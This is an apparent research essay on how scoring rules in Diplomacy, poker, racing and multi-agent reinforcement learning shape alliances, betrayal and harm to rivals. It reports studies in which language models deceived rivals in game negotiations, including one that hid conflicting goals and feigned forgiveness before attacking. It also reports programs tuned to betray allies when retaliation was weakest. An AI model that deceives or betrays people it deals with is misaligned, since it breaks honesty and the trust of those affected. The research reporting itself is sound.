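*Tournament Scoring* (2020) compares scoring systems on a board where England has 12 centres, Russia 9, Turkey 8 and Italy 5, and the other three players are out. The table shows what Italy would score in four situations. The last column assumes that England wins in the tenth year and that Italy still has its 5 centres.

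| Scoring system | Draw now | Draw after taking a centre from England | Draw after taking a centre from Turkey | Solo by England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw-size: survivors share 100 points equally | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Squared centres: each survivor's share of the board total | 10.9 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 1 |
| World DipCon 2025: mainly 10 points per centre | 65 | 75 | 75 | 20 |

*Tournament Scoring* derives draw-size scoring from the game's own rules. This system gives Italy a strong reason to stop England and no reason to collect centres. It also gives the other three players a reason to eliminate Italy, since each of their shares would rise from 25 to 33.3 no matter which of them eliminated it.

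The second row follows *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System*, in which a player with S centres contributes S² + 4S + 16 to the board total. Italy gains slightly more by taking a centre from England than from Turkey, because weakening the largest power reduces that total more. Under NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024), the two captures are worth the same. Survivors also share 60 points, and the leader gets a bonus of 2 points per centre, but second place gets no bonus.

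The C-Diplo system comes closest to graded placement. It awards 1 point per centre, and 38 for having the most centres and 14 for having the second most. If Turkey takes one centre from Russia, the two swap places and Turkey gets the 14 points. If Turkey takes one from England instead, it only draws level with Russia, so Russia, the rival just ahead, is again the better target.

### Stop the leader or fight for second?

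Diplomacy players have argued for decades about what a losing player should do. In 1974 the game's designer, Calhamer, wrote against players who were satisfied with second place, according to Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum*. The game recognises only wins and draws, so in his view there is no second place to play for. *Two Fallacies* (2018) adds that if someone wins, the player with the next most centres may be more to blame than anyone else for not preventing it.

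The "strong second" school wants to recognise good results short of a win. Film Stories reports a similar view among players of other games, that someone who can't affect who wins should finish as high as possible. Attacking the leader can also seem unfair. In the racing game Mario Kart, a driver in seventh place may receive a blue shell, which skips everyone else and hits the leader. Firing it helps the driver in second place but not the one in seventh. Duncan notes that a winner chosen by a kingmaker may find the victory hollow, and the player who misses out may resent it.

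Much depends on whether the player who stops the leader can still gain something by it. If Italy stops England, it can still get a share of a draw, so under draw-size scoring, following the convention is in Italy's interest. Cleo's race has no draws, so hitting Ana would only replace one winner with another. Calhamer's argument for Diplomacy therefore doesn't show that Cleo should hit Ana.

A reward for second place also changes what a leader can offer. England could promise Russia second place in return for being left alone, which would be worth a lot to Russia under C-Diplo but nothing under draw-size scoring. A convention of stopping the leader, however, makes an early lead risky, as in Gürtler and Münster's contest, where nobody wants to take one. Either convention can work if everyone knows it. Film Stories attributes much of the anger about kingmaking to players who each assume a different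 unwritten rule.

### Paying players for their own welfare

Another way to avoid the dispute is to have no winner. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules so that the game ends after a fixed number of years and players try to maximise their own welfare points. Each winter, a player receives one point for every supply centre they control, minus one for every military unit they have. Italy, with 5 centres and 2 units, would get 3 points. Italy can keep earning points however far ahead England is, so its own result isn't settled until the game ends.

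Italy still has a reason to attack, because a captured centre earns points every year. But all players can now gain together by disarming, whereas in standard Diplomacy one player's gain is always another's loss. Mukobi and colleagues prove that disarmament can be an equilibrium in a simplified version with six or more players. Everyone occupies a neutral centre and disbands their units in an agreed winter, and if anyone breaks the agreement, the others seize that player's centres. The earlier they disarm, the more points they all get. The plan can fail if they disarm exactly two years before the end, because someone could then rearm and seize undefended centres too late for the others to retaliate.

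Mukobi and colleagues also had language models from 2023, including GPT-4, play both versions. The models captured fewer centres from each other in Welfare Diplomacy than in the standard game. They had received the rules as text and had not been trained on either game's reward, so this shows how they responded to a description of the incentives, not how training on the rewards would change their play. Most of the models achieved high welfare by disarming together, but other players could easily exploit them.

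## When do players join forces against another?

In Welfare Diplomacy, all the players can gain by disarming together. But when rewards add up to a fixed total, no agreement can benefit everyone, so two players have no reason to make one. With three players, two can gain at the third's expense. If Ana, Ben and Cleo have equal chances of winning a prize of 1, each can expect 1/3. If Ana and Ben shut Cleo out and keep equal chances, each of them can expect 1/2.

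An alliance can also make an attack worthwhile, because the allies can share the burden. However, each ally may do even better by breaking the agreement.

### The alliance dilemma

Hughes and colleagues define an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma between two players in a larger zero-sum game. They hold the other players' behaviour fixed and let each of the two either cooperate with the other or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S. The two face a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, and if they have at least one of two reasons to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

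Two small games illustrate the two temptations. In both, three players simultaneously choose 0 or 1, and each gets 1/3 if all choose the same number. Otherwise, one player has chosen differently from the other two. In Odd One Out, that player gets 1 and the others get nothing. In Matching, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. Suppose Cleo chooses 0 every time.

| Ana's and Ben's situation | Odd One Out | Matching |
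|---|---|---|
| To cooperate, choose | 0 | 1 |
| Both cooperate (R) | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |
| Both defect (P) | 0 each | 1/3 each |
| Lone defector (T) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Lone cooperator (S) | 0 | 0 |
| Temptation | Greed | Fear |

In Odd One Out, Ana and Ben could win the whole prize by taking turns choosing 1, averaging 1/2 each. Even without taking turns, each would average 3/8 if both chose 0 three-quarters of the time. But if Ben chooses 0 with probability y, Ana earns y/3 on average by choosing 0 and y by choosing 1, so she does better by defecting (choosing 1) whenever Ben might cooperate. In Matching, if Ben cooperates with probability y, Ana earns y/2 by cooperating and y/2 + (1 − y)/3 by defecting, so she should cooperate only if she is certain that Ben will.

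Hughes and colleagues trained pairs of simple learners against a stubborn third player, changing each learner's policy in small steps to increase its reward. In Odd One Out, both learners tended to stop choosing 0, which left them with nothing and the stubborn player with everything. In Matching, both ended up choosing 0 and got 1/3 each, unless they started out cooperating perfectly. The learners followed their rewards correctly, but each learner's own reward favoured defection even though an alliance would have benefited the pair.

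To estimate how common such situations are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games with two choices each. They varied the rewards for being the only player to choose 0 or the only one to choose 1, and tried eleven levels of stubbornness for the third player. In 54 per cent of the games, at least one level created an alliance dilemma. In 12 per cent of those, the dilemma was strict, meaning that the pair also did better by always cooperating than by taking turns to exploit each other. Because the rewards were chosen at random and one level was enough for a game to count, these percentages don't measure how often contestants in a race or a promotion contest face the same problem.

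### The Gifting game

Hughes and colleagues then built a longer game, called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. The game ends after fifteen turns, when nobody has any chips of their own colour left. The player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for the lead share it.

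If everyone always discards, all three finish with no chips and get 1/3 each. This is an equilibrium, because giving a chip away can only help a rival. But if Ana and Ben swap even one chip and everyone discards the rest, those two share the prize and Cleo gets nothing. The table shows the rewards of Ana, Ben and Cleo, in that order, when only one possible swap remains.

| | Ben gives Ana a chip | Ben discards |
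|---|---|---|
| Ana gives Ben a chip | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Ana discards | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Ana and Ben are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers a swap to no swap, but would rather receive a chip without giving one. Since players move in turn, whoever gives a chip first has to trust the other to give one in return.

Three independent learners, each a neural network with a memory of the game so far, did not develop that trust. Some gave chips at first, but giving soon fell to zero and every game became a three-way draw. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a bot that copied the first learner's actions. The first learner learned that its gifts would be returned, and the two shared the prize. The third player could no longer affect its own reward, which explains the random play mentioned in the last section.

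### Contracts among learners

The bot showed that a learner could use a reliable partner. To let learners become reliable themselves, Hughes and colleagues added contracts. Before each move, a player could name a partner and an action for each of them. If two players made matching offers, both had to take the agreed actions. When two learners could sign contracts and the third could not, the two consistently shared the prize and the third got nothing. When all three could sign, they competed to be in the pair, and players who signed more contracts finished with more chips.

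In a second version, a player could break a contract but lost 1 if it failed to deliver within six time steps. This was harder to learn because players act almost at random early in training and often break their promises, so they learn never to sign. Hughes and colleagues prevented this by sometimes forcing players to offer the same contract. The players first signed agreements to discard, and later agreements to exchange chips. Two of them usually ended up sharing the prize, though they gave fewer chips than under binding contracts.

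Contracts are usually a remedy for wasteful conflict. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, proved for a broad class of games that self-interested players will reach the outcome with the highest total reward if they have a rich enough choice of contracts. In Gifting, the total is always 1, so contracts can only move reward from one player to another. Hughes and colleagues compare the exchange of chips to economic output, while warning that the model is a toy, but to the third player the exchange looks more like a cartel, because the other two gain at that player's expense.

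The experiments support only the conclusion that the reward favoured joint exclusion and that simple learners couldn't organise it until they had a way to make credible promises. The designers also allowed contracts only between two players, so any effective alliance had to leave someone out. Players in Gifting have no way to attack each other's chips, so Cleo loses her share of the prize only because two rivals help each other.

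The result also depends on the prizes. Suppose Gifting used graded placement, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three places, and tied players split the rewards for the places they occupy. An alliance would raise each ally's reward from 0 to 1/2, and a successful betrayal would add another 1/2 for the betrayer. Under winner-take-all, the alliance adds only 1/6, while betrayal again adds 1/2. Graded placement therefore makes an alliance more attractive relative to betrayal, but a player who can safely betray an ally still gains by doing so.

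### Alliances without promises

Poker players often cooperate against someone without making a deal, each for selfish reasons. This is legal, and players also call it implicit or tacit collusion. They distinguish it from collusion in which partners secretly share winnings or information, which is cheating.

In an example from Card Player's *Cooperative Play in Hyper Turbos*, nine players remain in a qualifying tournament that awards eight equal seats in a bigger event. The player with the fewest chips bets them all, an amount only slightly more than the compulsory bet. Every player with a large stack should call. If all the hands are random and there are no ties, the short-stacked player wins half the time against one caller but only one time in nine against eight. *Poker concepts I understood before poker* (2021) adds that the callers may then check, which means they stop betting against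 each other. A further bet might drive out the one hand that would have eliminated the short-stacked player.

Players have little reason to betray each other here, because all the seats are worth the same. A player with a large stack gains almost nothing by taking chips from another such player, and risks losing a seat by trying. At this point the tournament is a single-loser game, so the weakest player is the natural target, as Huang, Hsueh and Zhao predict.

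This changes little when the prizes are slightly unequal. In another example from Card Player, three players hold 100, 100 and 1 chips and compete for prizes of 54, 46 and 0. Under the Independent Chip Model, each large stack is worth nearly 50. If the two leaders bet everything against each other at even odds, one finishes last and the other almost certainly wins, so each can expect only about 27. The expected prize of the player with one chip rises from less than 1 to about 46. The model ignores the order in which players must act and bet, as Li and Huang (2026) note in *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*.

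A player whose own seat is safe may have little reason to join an attack on a rival. A reader of Card Player's *The Rules Guy* described a player with plenty of chips who needed to add only 500 to challenge an opponent who was all in for 3,500, but folded. The tournament staff gave the player who folded a three-round penalty. The opponent went on to win a seat, and the reader just missed one. Sparing a weak rival can look more suspicious than attacking one, because it takes away a chance for the other contestants to move up.

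### Later work on learned alliances

Research after Hughes and colleagues' 2020 experiments found other ways for learning agents to form alliances. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) used no contracts. During training, randomly chosen groups of agents shared part of their rewards, but each agent had only unreliable information about who was sharing with whom, so it had to judge the others by their behavior. Baker then tested the agents with purely selfish rewards.

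One test used Oasis, a survival game in which three agents can attack each other and there is enough food for two. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each time step it survives and a large penalty when it dies, then returns to the game. Agents trained selfishly fought without forming an alliance, and deaths were spread fairly evenly. When agents had trained with shared rewards, two of them kept the third away from the food, so the third suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode.

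A method intended to encourage cooperation thus taught two agents to gang up on a third. They still did worse than agents trained as a fixed team of two, and the alliances took millions of practice episodes to emerge. Oasis does not reward rank, and its total reward rises when fewer agents die, so scarcity alone can make it worthwhile to exclude another player.

So Long Sucker seems a better test because players normally need allies along the way and have to betray them in the end. Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented the game in 1950. The last of four players to survive wins (*So Long Sucker*, 2024). In *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, Sharan and Adak (2024) trained programs to play it, but they removed the negotiations and replaced the usual scores for finishing position with winner-take-all. Most of the training reward came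 from making legal moves quickly. The programs reached about half the maximum reward and still made some illegal moves. Sharan and Adak did not measure alliances, so their results mainly show how well the programs learned the rules.

Contracts did work in Diplomacy, a much larger game. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) added them to programs that had already learned to play from human games and reinforcement learning. Before each turn, a program simulated possible deals and looked for ones that would benefit both sides. When pairs could agree on exact moves, programs that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical programs that could not. When pairs could agree only not to attack each other, the negotiating programs won up to 1.56 times as often.

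These contracts were binding. When Kramár and colleagues let programs break them, those that did so whenever it seemed advantageous won two or three times as often as those that kept them. The best defence was to punish the offender by choosing moves that maximised the punisher's own chance of winning minus the offender's chance. Unlike a reward for rank, this objective directly rewards harm to one particular rival.

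Kramár and colleagues then tuned a program to betray at the best moment against six punishers. It kept 99.8 per cent of its agreements not to attack, and usually waited to betray until late in the game, when its victims could no longer retaliate effectively. It won only 1.7 per cent more often than the punishers did. But punishing also hurts the punisher, so programs that continued to learn might stop doing it.

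### Alliances among language models

Language models can negotiate in ordinary sentences, without a special contract system. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put them into a conquest game based on Risk. Four players compete for twelve territories, and each has a secret objective to control two particular regions. The first to do so wins, and the others get nothing. Players see only their own and neighbouring territories. They can talk privately, attack, or help a rival by placing troops on its territory, and they are free to break their promises.

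O'Neill and colleagues ran 1,136 games using six models released between April 2025 and March 2026. The games included nearly 17,000 private negotiations, and 82 of the games had a human player. The models received instructions but no training on the game. The action that opened a conversation was called "collude", and its description included instructions to form alliances and propose deals, so the games can't show whether the models would have thought of joining forces by themselves.

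In games without people, the models reached a deal in 94 per cent of their negotiations, compared with about 74 per cent for human players. The models made more promises per deal and were about six times as likely as people to promise troops to a rival. They kept 70 per cent of their promises and people kept 65 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models were deceptive in about a fifth of their negotiations, judging by the private reasons they gave for their moves.

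In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, made alliances with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue betrayed Yellow too, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and accepted more troops. Yellow won on turn 17 by attacking Blue.

O'Neill and colleagues also changed the instructions or options of one player at a time and replayed 162 starting positions.

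| Change to one player | Games won by that player |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% |
| Negotiates with only one partner | 16.7% |
| Asks for better terms | 30.9% |
| Asks for more troops | 30.9% |
| Uses deception when necessary | 32.7% |

A player who couldn't negotiate won about half as often as usual, though the others still had to fight each other for the prize. Exclusion was therefore less complete than in Gifting. Players with a single partner also won less often, but this could be due to chance. Instructions to deceive raised the rate of deceptive negotiations from 21 to 83 per cent, but the share of promises kept fell only from 71 to 62 per cent. The deceptive players apparently gained more by misleading others about their intentions than by breaking specific promises.

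It is less clear whom the players attacked. O'Neill and colleagues measured how far a player's attack targets differed from the rivals it approached for talks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.93 on average and people 0.85, which suggests that the models mostly attacked rivals they weren't talking to. But the measure compares how many times a player attacked and approached each rival, so a player who attacked one rival ten times and approached it once would score 0.9. O'Neill and colleagues did not report whether players attacked whoever was closest to winning. Secret objectives and hidden territories would often have made that player hard to identify.

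## What do agents learn in free-for-all training?

The language models in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game attacked and made deals without any training on its reward. An agent that does train on a reward for final rank may instead learn to avoid fights. In an elimination game, every survivor moves up one place when a rival drops out, whoever caused it, so the easiest way to climb is often to let the others fight.

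### The price of a fight

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan are equally good players in a battle royale with graded placement. As calculated earlier, the first player to drop out loses 1 in expected reward, and each survivor gains 1/3. If Ana fights Dan at even odds, her expected reward falls by 1/3, while Ben and Cleo gain 1/3 each by staying out. She would have to win three out of four such fights to break even.

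With n equal players left, a fighter needs to win with probability (n − 1)/n. The figure is the same under winner-take-all, where a victory raises the chance of the prize from 1/n to 1/(n − 1) and a defeat lowers it to zero. Only in the final duel, when no bystander is left to benefit, is an even fight no worse than waiting. (If the winner could seize the loser's weapons, as poker players seize chips, fighting would be more attractive.)

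A bonus for eliminations changes the chance of winning that a fighter needs. The table gives that chance with and without a bonus of 2/3, the value of one place. It counts only the bonus from the fight in question.

| Players left | Graded placement alone | With a bonus of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |

The bonus also gives players a reason to eliminate a weak rival before someone else does. If Ben eliminates Dan, Cleo still moves up a place, but she can no longer earn the bonus for eliminating him.

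In the competitive level of the shooting game by Wang and colleagues, an agent's score is 0.75 times the share of its opponents that it defeated, plus 0.25 times the share of the match that it survived. Placement doesn't count. With four agents, defeating one opponent adds 0.25, as much as surviving the whole match. An agent that hides until the end scores 0.25, while one that defeats two opponents and dies halfway through scores 0.625.

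Early in training, agents can barely aim and lose most of their fights, so they have reason to avoid fighting even in a duel, where there are no bystanders. Passive play is therefore evidence of the bystander's advantage only if it persists after agents have learned to fight.

### Hiding without bystanders

In several recent team games, agents easily became passive when there were only two sides. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, each team earns reward when its average health improves relative to the other team's, and gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end. Agents often avoided combat, more likely because they expected to lose than because of the penalty alone, since two equally good teams would average 0 whether they fought or not. To discourage evasion, *TABX* gives the learning team a loss if time runs out when both teams are equally healthy.

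Rewarding kills doesn't necessarily stop agents from hiding. In *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), agents play five against five. They get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, earn small rewards for kills, damage and useful healing, and lose reward when they die. Teams learned to hide in their own base area until the designers also penalised them for standing there.

A large enough reward for damage has the opposite effect. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set of two-player fighting games in which an agent's reward at each step, apart from a scaling factor and a final bonus, is

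λ · (health the opponent loses) − (health the agent loses).

The designers use λ to control how aggressive the agents become. If λ is 1, two fighters who each take 10 points of damage both get a reward of 0. If λ is 3, the default for Street Fighter II and two other games, they both get 20. Both fighters can then gain from the same fight, which is impossible with a zero-sum reward.

Agents can also become more aggressive or more cautious when the incentive stays the same. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes a program that plays a two-player version of Generals.io, a game of territory and armies. Trained without extra rewards, the program soon spent most of its time gathering troops and making attacks that experienced players could fend off. The designers then added a reward for gaining land, army and castles relative to the opponent. With this reward, the program took fewer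 risks and won 72 per cent of its games against the version trained without it.

This extra reward did not penalise attacks, since halving the opponent's army improved the ratio as much as doubling one's own. The reward was also potential-based, meaning that it rewarded changes in a score of the position, so its total over a game depended only on the first and last positions. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that, under standard conditions, such rewards leave a learner's best policies unchanged. The early aggression was therefore probably a habit that the program had trouble unlearning, rather than the play that the reward for winning favoured.

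### Four players in Tron and Pommerman

Most free-for-all experiments with more than two players are older and small by current standards. In 2019, Shmakov and colleagues trained agents to play four-player Tron on a 15-by-15 board. Each player leaves a wall behind as it moves and can make rivals crash by cutting off their space. An agent earned 1 for each move it survived, lost 1 for crashing and gained 10 for being the sole winner.

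This reward mainly encourages agents to survive longer. An agent that survives 50 moves and then crashes earns 49, while the sole winner of a game that lasts 30 moves earns 40. Trapping rivals early can therefore reduce an agent's total reward, much as a kill did in Fanti's middle version.

Shmakov and colleagues ran a tournament of 25,000 games with nine trained agents and three simple scripted ones, and ranked them by the order in which they crashed. The top two had trained only against scripted opponents that occasionally made random moves. All six agents that had trained against copies of themselves ranked lower. Part of the top two's advantage may have come from familiarity with the scripted players, which also took part in the tournament. The researchers recorded final places but not how often one player trapped another, so the results don't show whether an agent won by attacking or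 by staying out of trouble.

Pommerman, a four-player game based on Bomberman, provides more evidence of hiding. Players move around a grid and place bombs, which explode ten steps later and destroy nearby wooden walls and players. In the free-for-all version used in *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022), the winner gets 1 and everyone else gets −1. A beginner's bomb is most likely to kill the beginner who placed it. *Pommerman* (2018), by the game's makers, notes that placing bombs is correlated with losing, although a player must use them well to win.

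The clearest free-for-all example is a student-scale experiment, *Automated Gaming Pommerman* (2019). One learner played against three scripted agents. It stopped placing bombs, found a corner between two walls and waited for the others to eliminate themselves. This looks like the bystander's strategy, but the learner lost all five reported games. A second learner, also trained on demonstrations, placed bombs and eliminated about one opponent per game. It typically came second, which earned no more reward than coming last.

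*Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) explains the passivity without reference to bystanders. Opponents in Pommerman often blow themselves up by accident, and the learner is then rewarded for whatever it was doing. These accidental rewards, together with the delay before a bomb explodes, commonly lead agents to stop placing bombs. Games in that experiment ended as soon as one agent died, so no agent could wait for several rivals to drop out.

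The same behaviour appeared in the team version of Pommerman. *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (2018) describes the agent that ranked first among learning agents in a competition that year. In its first stage of training, under the default reward, the agent learned to hide from explosions and pick up items. It began to blow up walls actively only after its designers added a reward for collecting more items.

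However, an agent can harm its rivals without ever placing a bomb. According to *Skynet* (2019), it is easy to train one that wins by standing diagonally next to a scripted opponent, which then gets stuck beside its own bomb. Counting bombs would miss this kind of aggression. Whether an agent waits or attacks can also depend on the opponent. The agent in *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) let active opponents come to it, but went after those that could not leave their corner of the board.

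Skilled players of a ranked game can be selective in the same way. Li and colleagues' 2020 mahjong program can take points from a particular rival by winning with a tile that the rival discards. However, a player with a late lead may do better by not taking points from a weak rival.

Newer work on battle royales adds little about harming rivals. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Neural MMO, a survival world inspired by battle royales, where agents normally gather food and fight. The researchers turned combat off and used two agents, either of which could win by outliving the other. Fanti's two-agent "free-for-all" runs allowed attacks but also had no third agent that could stay out of a fight.

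### One crossroads, three rewards

Song and colleagues changed the reward but kept the same basic game. In Crossroads, agents have to cross a junction and can block each other with their bodies.

| Reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Each agent minimises its own travel time | They rushed forward, crashed in the middle and caused a traffic jam |
| All agents minimise the travel time of the last to arrive | They waited for each other |
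| Two teams of four; the first team to get everyone across gets 1 and the other gets 0 | One agent from each team blocked the other team until its own teammates had crossed |

Agents did damage under both the first and third rewards, but in different ways. Under the first, they crashed because they were rushing, and the crashes slowed down the agents that caused them. Under the third, blocking was useful because it slowed the other team. Counting only collisions might have made the agents with individual rewards seem more hostile.

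The experiment fits the view that competition makes obstruction worthwhile. But the third reward sets two teams against each other, and all of one team's loss goes to the other. Song and colleagues did not report what happens when every agent competes separately for places. They described the blocking but did not count how often it occurred. The blockers also had teammates who benefited from their sacrifice, whereas a lone racer who stopped to block one rival would fall behind the rest of the field.

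### A racing program that learned to push

In racing, every driver competes against the whole field, and a slight bump can drop a rival several places. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe GT Sophy, a Sony AI program that beat some of the best human players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Each race had eight cars, four of them driven by copies of the program.

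GT Sophy's main reward was for progress along the track. This alone did not teach it to win, because an agent behind a fast car could get plenty of reward by following it without risking a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a passing bonus, which applied to rivals between 20 metres behind the agent and 40 metres ahead. The agent gained reward in proportion to the ground it gained on each of these rivals, and lost reward when one gained ground on it. No part of the reward depended on final place.

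The bonus nevertheless creates an incentive similar to that of a rank-based reward. Suppose four cars are within 20 metres of each other and Ana nudges Ben, who loses one metre. Ben has lost ground to three rivals, so his bonus falls by 3, while Ana, Cleo and Dan gain 1 each. Ana gains a third of what Ben loses, as she would in a symmetric contest with four players. If she instead drives one metre further, her bonus rises by 3 and she also gets the reward for progress.

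In a duel, Ana's bonus would rise by 1 for each metre she gained and each metre she set her rival back. More rivals therefore make speed more valuable but don't reduce the value of a nudge. Once Ben is more than 20 metres behind, Ana gets nothing for slowing him further, so the bonus, like graded placement, encourages just enough damage to get clear of him.

### Collision penalties that were too strong or too weak

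The designers penalised collisions to discourage such nudges, but needed several attempts to get the penalties right. Sony AI recounts these attempts in *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022).

| Penalty | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| For any collision, in the first tests | Sometimes braked near other cars or gave way to them |
| Very large, for any collision | Pulled over, let everyone pass and then drove alone |
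| Only for collisions that the rules blamed on the agent | Pushed opponents out of the way and blocked aggressively |
| Small for any collision, with extra penalties for serious ones | Raced competitively with few infractions |

The agent that pulled over had found the safest way to avoid a penalty. Any contact counted, even if another car caused it, so being near other cars was a risk. The designers had penalized contact so heavily that the agent stopped competing.

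The designers meant the third version to be fairer. They tried to write rules that imitated the judgment of stewards, the human officials who decide who is to blame for a collision. Every set of rules had loopholes that let the agent hit an opponent without a penalty. About a week before GT Sophy's first public race, in July 2021, test drivers warned that officials would disqualify the agent for its driving.

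The solution combined several penalties. A small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, and a second grew with the square of the speed difference when the agent hit a car from behind. On the fastest track, a third applied to collisions that were probably the agent's fault. In the July event, the four GT Sophy cars together received two collision penalties and a warning, and the human drivers received one penalty.

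The successive versions also differed in driving skill and training opponents, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. Wurman and colleagues isolated it in a separate experiment by removing parts of the collision penalty, retraining the agents and racing them against the final version, four against four. They counted "questionable collisions", a rough indication of contact that stewards might punish. The agents became notably more aggressive as penalties were removed, and the test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

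This is good evidence that the rest of the reward did not keep agents from hitting rivals, but weaker evidence that they hit rivals in order to gain from it. In a retrospective, *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), Sony AI says that the early agents crashed into opponents on purpose, but an agent that drives as fast as possible and isn't penalised for contact would also collide more often. One way to tell the difference would be to remove the passing bonus and see whether the extra collisions remain. Wurman and colleagues did train agents without the bonus, but their published comparison gives only those agents' points and not their collisions.

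### The same reward with different opponents

Training opponents mattered too. With the reward unchanged, the designers trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents.

Agents that had raced only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Wurman and colleagues describe these agents as too aggressive, but Sony AI attributes the collisions to a lack of variety among the opponents, which left the agents unable to handle any other style of driving. The same number of collisions can therefore be interpreted as hostility or as clumsiness.

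Agents trained against reckless drivers learned to keep their distance and were no longer competitive. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in opponents and well-behaved trained ones scored the most points, and they had fewer questionable collisions than agents trained against only built-in opponents.

Racing against copies of itself did not fully prepare GT Sophy to race people, who brake a little earlier at difficult corners. An agent that doesn't expect this runs into them and gets a penalty. Wurman and colleagues point out that in Go or chess, one player's mistake never leads to a penalty for the other. Because it can in a race, an agent also has to protect rivals from the consequences of their own mistakes.

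Later Gran Turismo agents still needed explicit penalties. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) gives its camera-based agent a fixed penalty for any contact with another car and a second penalty that grows with the square of the speed difference.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) instead had a language model write the reward for agents that should win races while obeying the rules and being a good sport. Each agent started last against 19 built-in cars, and failed if it spent more time touching other cars, or off the track, than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All 10 agents passed when a person commented on the driving after each round of training, but only 3 of 10 did when a language model gave the comments. Some may have failed by taking shortcuts, so the pass rate measures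 rule-breaking in general, not just harm to rivals.

### Formula 1 without contact

*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice of reward more directly. Its agents learn how much fuel and battery energy to use on each lap and when to change tyres. Only two cars race, and they can't collide. One can hurt the other mainly by staying just ahead of it, because a car between 0.2 and 1.35 seconds behind drives in disturbed air and, on the track studied, loses time.

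Fieni and colleagues chose not to reward agents only for winning. They say that doing so makes training unstable and leads agents to concentrate on interfering with each other, though they present no data on this. Each lap, an agent's reward is its lead over the other car in seconds, which is negative for the car behind, and the winner gets a bonus at the end.

Their formulas make the resulting game constant-sum, although they describe it as non-zero-sum. If Ana is two seconds ahead of Ben, she gets 2 for that lap and he gets −2, and the only other reward is the fixed bonus. If Ana slows Ben by one second with ten laps to go, she gains 10 over the rest of the race and he loses 10, just as if she had driven one second faster. The new reward therefore keeps the full incentive to slow the opponent down, and extends it to a car that is certain to win, because that car still gains by increasing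 its lead.

If the agents did interfere less, there are two better explanations. A reward on every lap makes it easier to learn which decisions save time. Fieni and colleagues also started with a policy trained to minimise the car's own race time, froze it, and let the agent learn only corrections to it.

The best agent's tactics mostly avoided harm. In one race, it stayed about 1.6 seconds behind its rival, just outside the disturbed air, and got in front by changing tyres three laps before the rival did, a manoeuvre known as an undercut. Late in the race, the rival could no longer win but still changed its worn tyres. The gap still counted towards its reward, so it had an incentive to keep driving well that a reward for winning alone would not have provided.

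### Comparisons that change one thing

A test of whether rank-based rewards teach agents to harm rivals would need to change only the reward, use a game with at least three players, and count harmful acts. Four of the studies above include comparisons close to this.

| Study | What changed | Players | Measure of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanti | Payments for kills and deaths | 2 | Kills | Close to zero either way |
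| *Artificial Generals Intelligence* | Extra reward for a better position | 2 | None; behaviour described | Less aggression |
| Song and colleagues | Reward and teams | Two teams of four in the competitive version | None; behaviour described | Blocking when teams competed |
| Wurman and colleagues | Collision penalties | 8 | Questionable collisions | More collisions with weaker penalties |

The first row refers to the two versions with boxes, between which Fanti changed only those payments. Only the last row covers an experiment that changed nothing but the reward, had many competitors, and counted harmful acts. However, it shows the effect of a smaller penalty for harm, not of replacing a reward for speed with a reward for rank.

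None of these comparisons changes only the number of players. GT Sophy learned a single policy from situations with zero, one, two, three or seven nearby opponents, so its behaviour can't be traced to any one of those numbers. Fanti also ran matches with four agents in two teams. Under the same rewards that had taught two lone agents to hold back, these agents almost always attacked an opponent within reach. But a single kill no longer ended the match, and because teammates shared their rewards, losing one did the team little harm. Either change could have brought the attacks back even if the number of players had no effect.

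Tron would be a good game for a cleaner test. The same learner could train in games of two, four and eight players, on boards that give each player the same amount of space, once with a reward for its own survival time and once with graded placement. The test would count moves that close off a rival's space but leave the attacker less room than another available move would. If the attacker's share determines what agents learn, such moves should become rarer under graded placement as the number of players grows, even among agents skilled enough to make them.

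## Do people sabotage rivals when they are ranked?

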